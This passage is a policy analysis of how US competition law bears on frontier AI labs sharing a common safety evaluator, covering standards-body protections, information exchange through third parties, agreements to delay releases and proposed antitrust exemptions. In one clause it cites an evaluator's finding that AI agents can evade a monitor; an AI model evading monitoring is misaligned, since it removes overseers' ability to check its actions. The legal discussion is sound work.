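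Companies are generally immune from competition law when they lobby a government together, so the labs could jointly ask Congress to name an evaluator. But officials cannot make an agreement immune merely by encouraging it, so any standards that the White House Accord's signatories develop together would still be subject to competition law.

Safety alone may not justify a restraint on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. An unnamed expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may bar agencies from trading competition for safety. A common evaluator has a better defence than safety, because comparable results help customers choose between labs. Labs would more readily accept an evaluator that refused to compare them, as METR did in its pilot, but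 the defence would then be weaker.

### What the law on standards bodies protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of those standards to check products, by the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, normally within 90 days of starting the work, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

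To qualify for protection under the 2004 law, a standards body must be open, balance different interests, seek consensus and give people a fair hearing. An evaluator that six labs chose in private would not meet this test, but a public body that wrote the standard and accredited evaluators might. The law protects the standards body but not the companies taking part.

A related law gives joint research ventures similar protection if they notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers this protection only partial for labs that want to slow development together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says formal notices are poorly suited to fast-moving research because researchers often need to warn one another quickly. This objection is reasonable for an urgent security flaw, but labs negotiating a two-year contract with an evaluator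 have time to file a notice.

### Excluding entrants, exchanging plans and agreeing to delay

The labs could create a legal problem if they make the evaluator's approval commercially important but hard for newcomers to get. The Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any startup. If it ran a members-only evaluator and customers began to require that evaluator's reports, an excluded lab could make an argument like Radiant Burners'. Published criteria, a reasonable price and an independent appeal would reduce that risk.

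An evaluator could also pass commercially sensitive information between labs that have no direct contact. Courts are dealing with this problem in cases about shared pricing software. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through one software supplier, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were giving the supplier current, non-public data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas in 2025, so the law is unsettled. The Justice Department has also settled a case against Agri Stats, which allegedly gave meat producers sensitive information that helped them raise prices, according to American Action Forum.

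METR does not sell pricing advice, and a finding that agents can evade a monitor is very different from a room rate. But if METR's private report to Alder revealed when Birch would release a model, Alder could delay its own release without fear of losing customers.

Averages offer less protection when there are few labs. If Alder scores 70 and learns that the average of the two labs is 60, it knows that Birch scored 50. Antitrust agencies used to offer a safe harbour for certain surveys of prices and costs in health care, which others treated as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of its value. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023. METR's pilot did not concern prices, but it would have failed two of those conditions because it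 involved only four companies and used current information.

An agreement to delay releases carries the most legal risk for the labs. On 18 September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company for allegedly agreeing to slow development. The subscribers rely heavily on the public replies to Amodei's essay, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Alder would be making its own decision if it promised not to release a model until its evaluator had finished. But if Alder and Birch promised each other to wait, a court might see an agreement to limit output, even with a respected evaluator as intermediary.

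A common standard can also become a limit that companies agree not to exceed. The European Commission fined carmakers who had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* puts the fine at about $1 billion. If labs agreed on a minimum set of tests, they would need to leave each lab free to accept more, or they might suppress competition on safety.

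### Guidance and proposed exemptions in 2025 and 2026

Legal caution can limit cooperation, as it has in the Forum. Its members have shared information about adversarial distillation, in which another developer secretly collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it. According to Just Security, they had not discussed how to counter it. Anthropic, as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards.

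Part of the uncertainty about what competition law allows dates from December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). They had published no guidance on AI safety by August. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial joint safety testing.

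Officials have been more open to safety collaboration than to an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes sharing incident reports, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as less risky than discussing capabilities, training investment or release timing. A common evaluator would handle both kinds of information, but labs could let it send the less risky kind to everyone and forbid it to pass on the rest.

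Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one, and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned firms write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gomez has a commercial interest in preventing his larger rivals from cooperating, but he would also be subject to any standard they set.

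Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an antitrust exemption and thought guidance would help. One suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. A draft contract with a common evaluator would suit that process because lawyers could examine its exact terms. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or European regulators from suing or investigating.

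Congress could offer wider protection. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In July the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with sponsors from both parties in the House. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to address listed security risks, including serious loss of control over AI. It would also protect coordinated delays if companies notified the Justice Department first.

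To prevent abuse, the bill would require a company to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk, and to have controls on how it used what it learned. Just Security's article, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, calls abuse highly unlikely under these conditions. But the single-purpose requirement could be a problem for a common evaluator, because labs want outside testing partly to win the trust of customers and investors. A plaintiff could cite that commercial motive to argue that the exemption did not apply.
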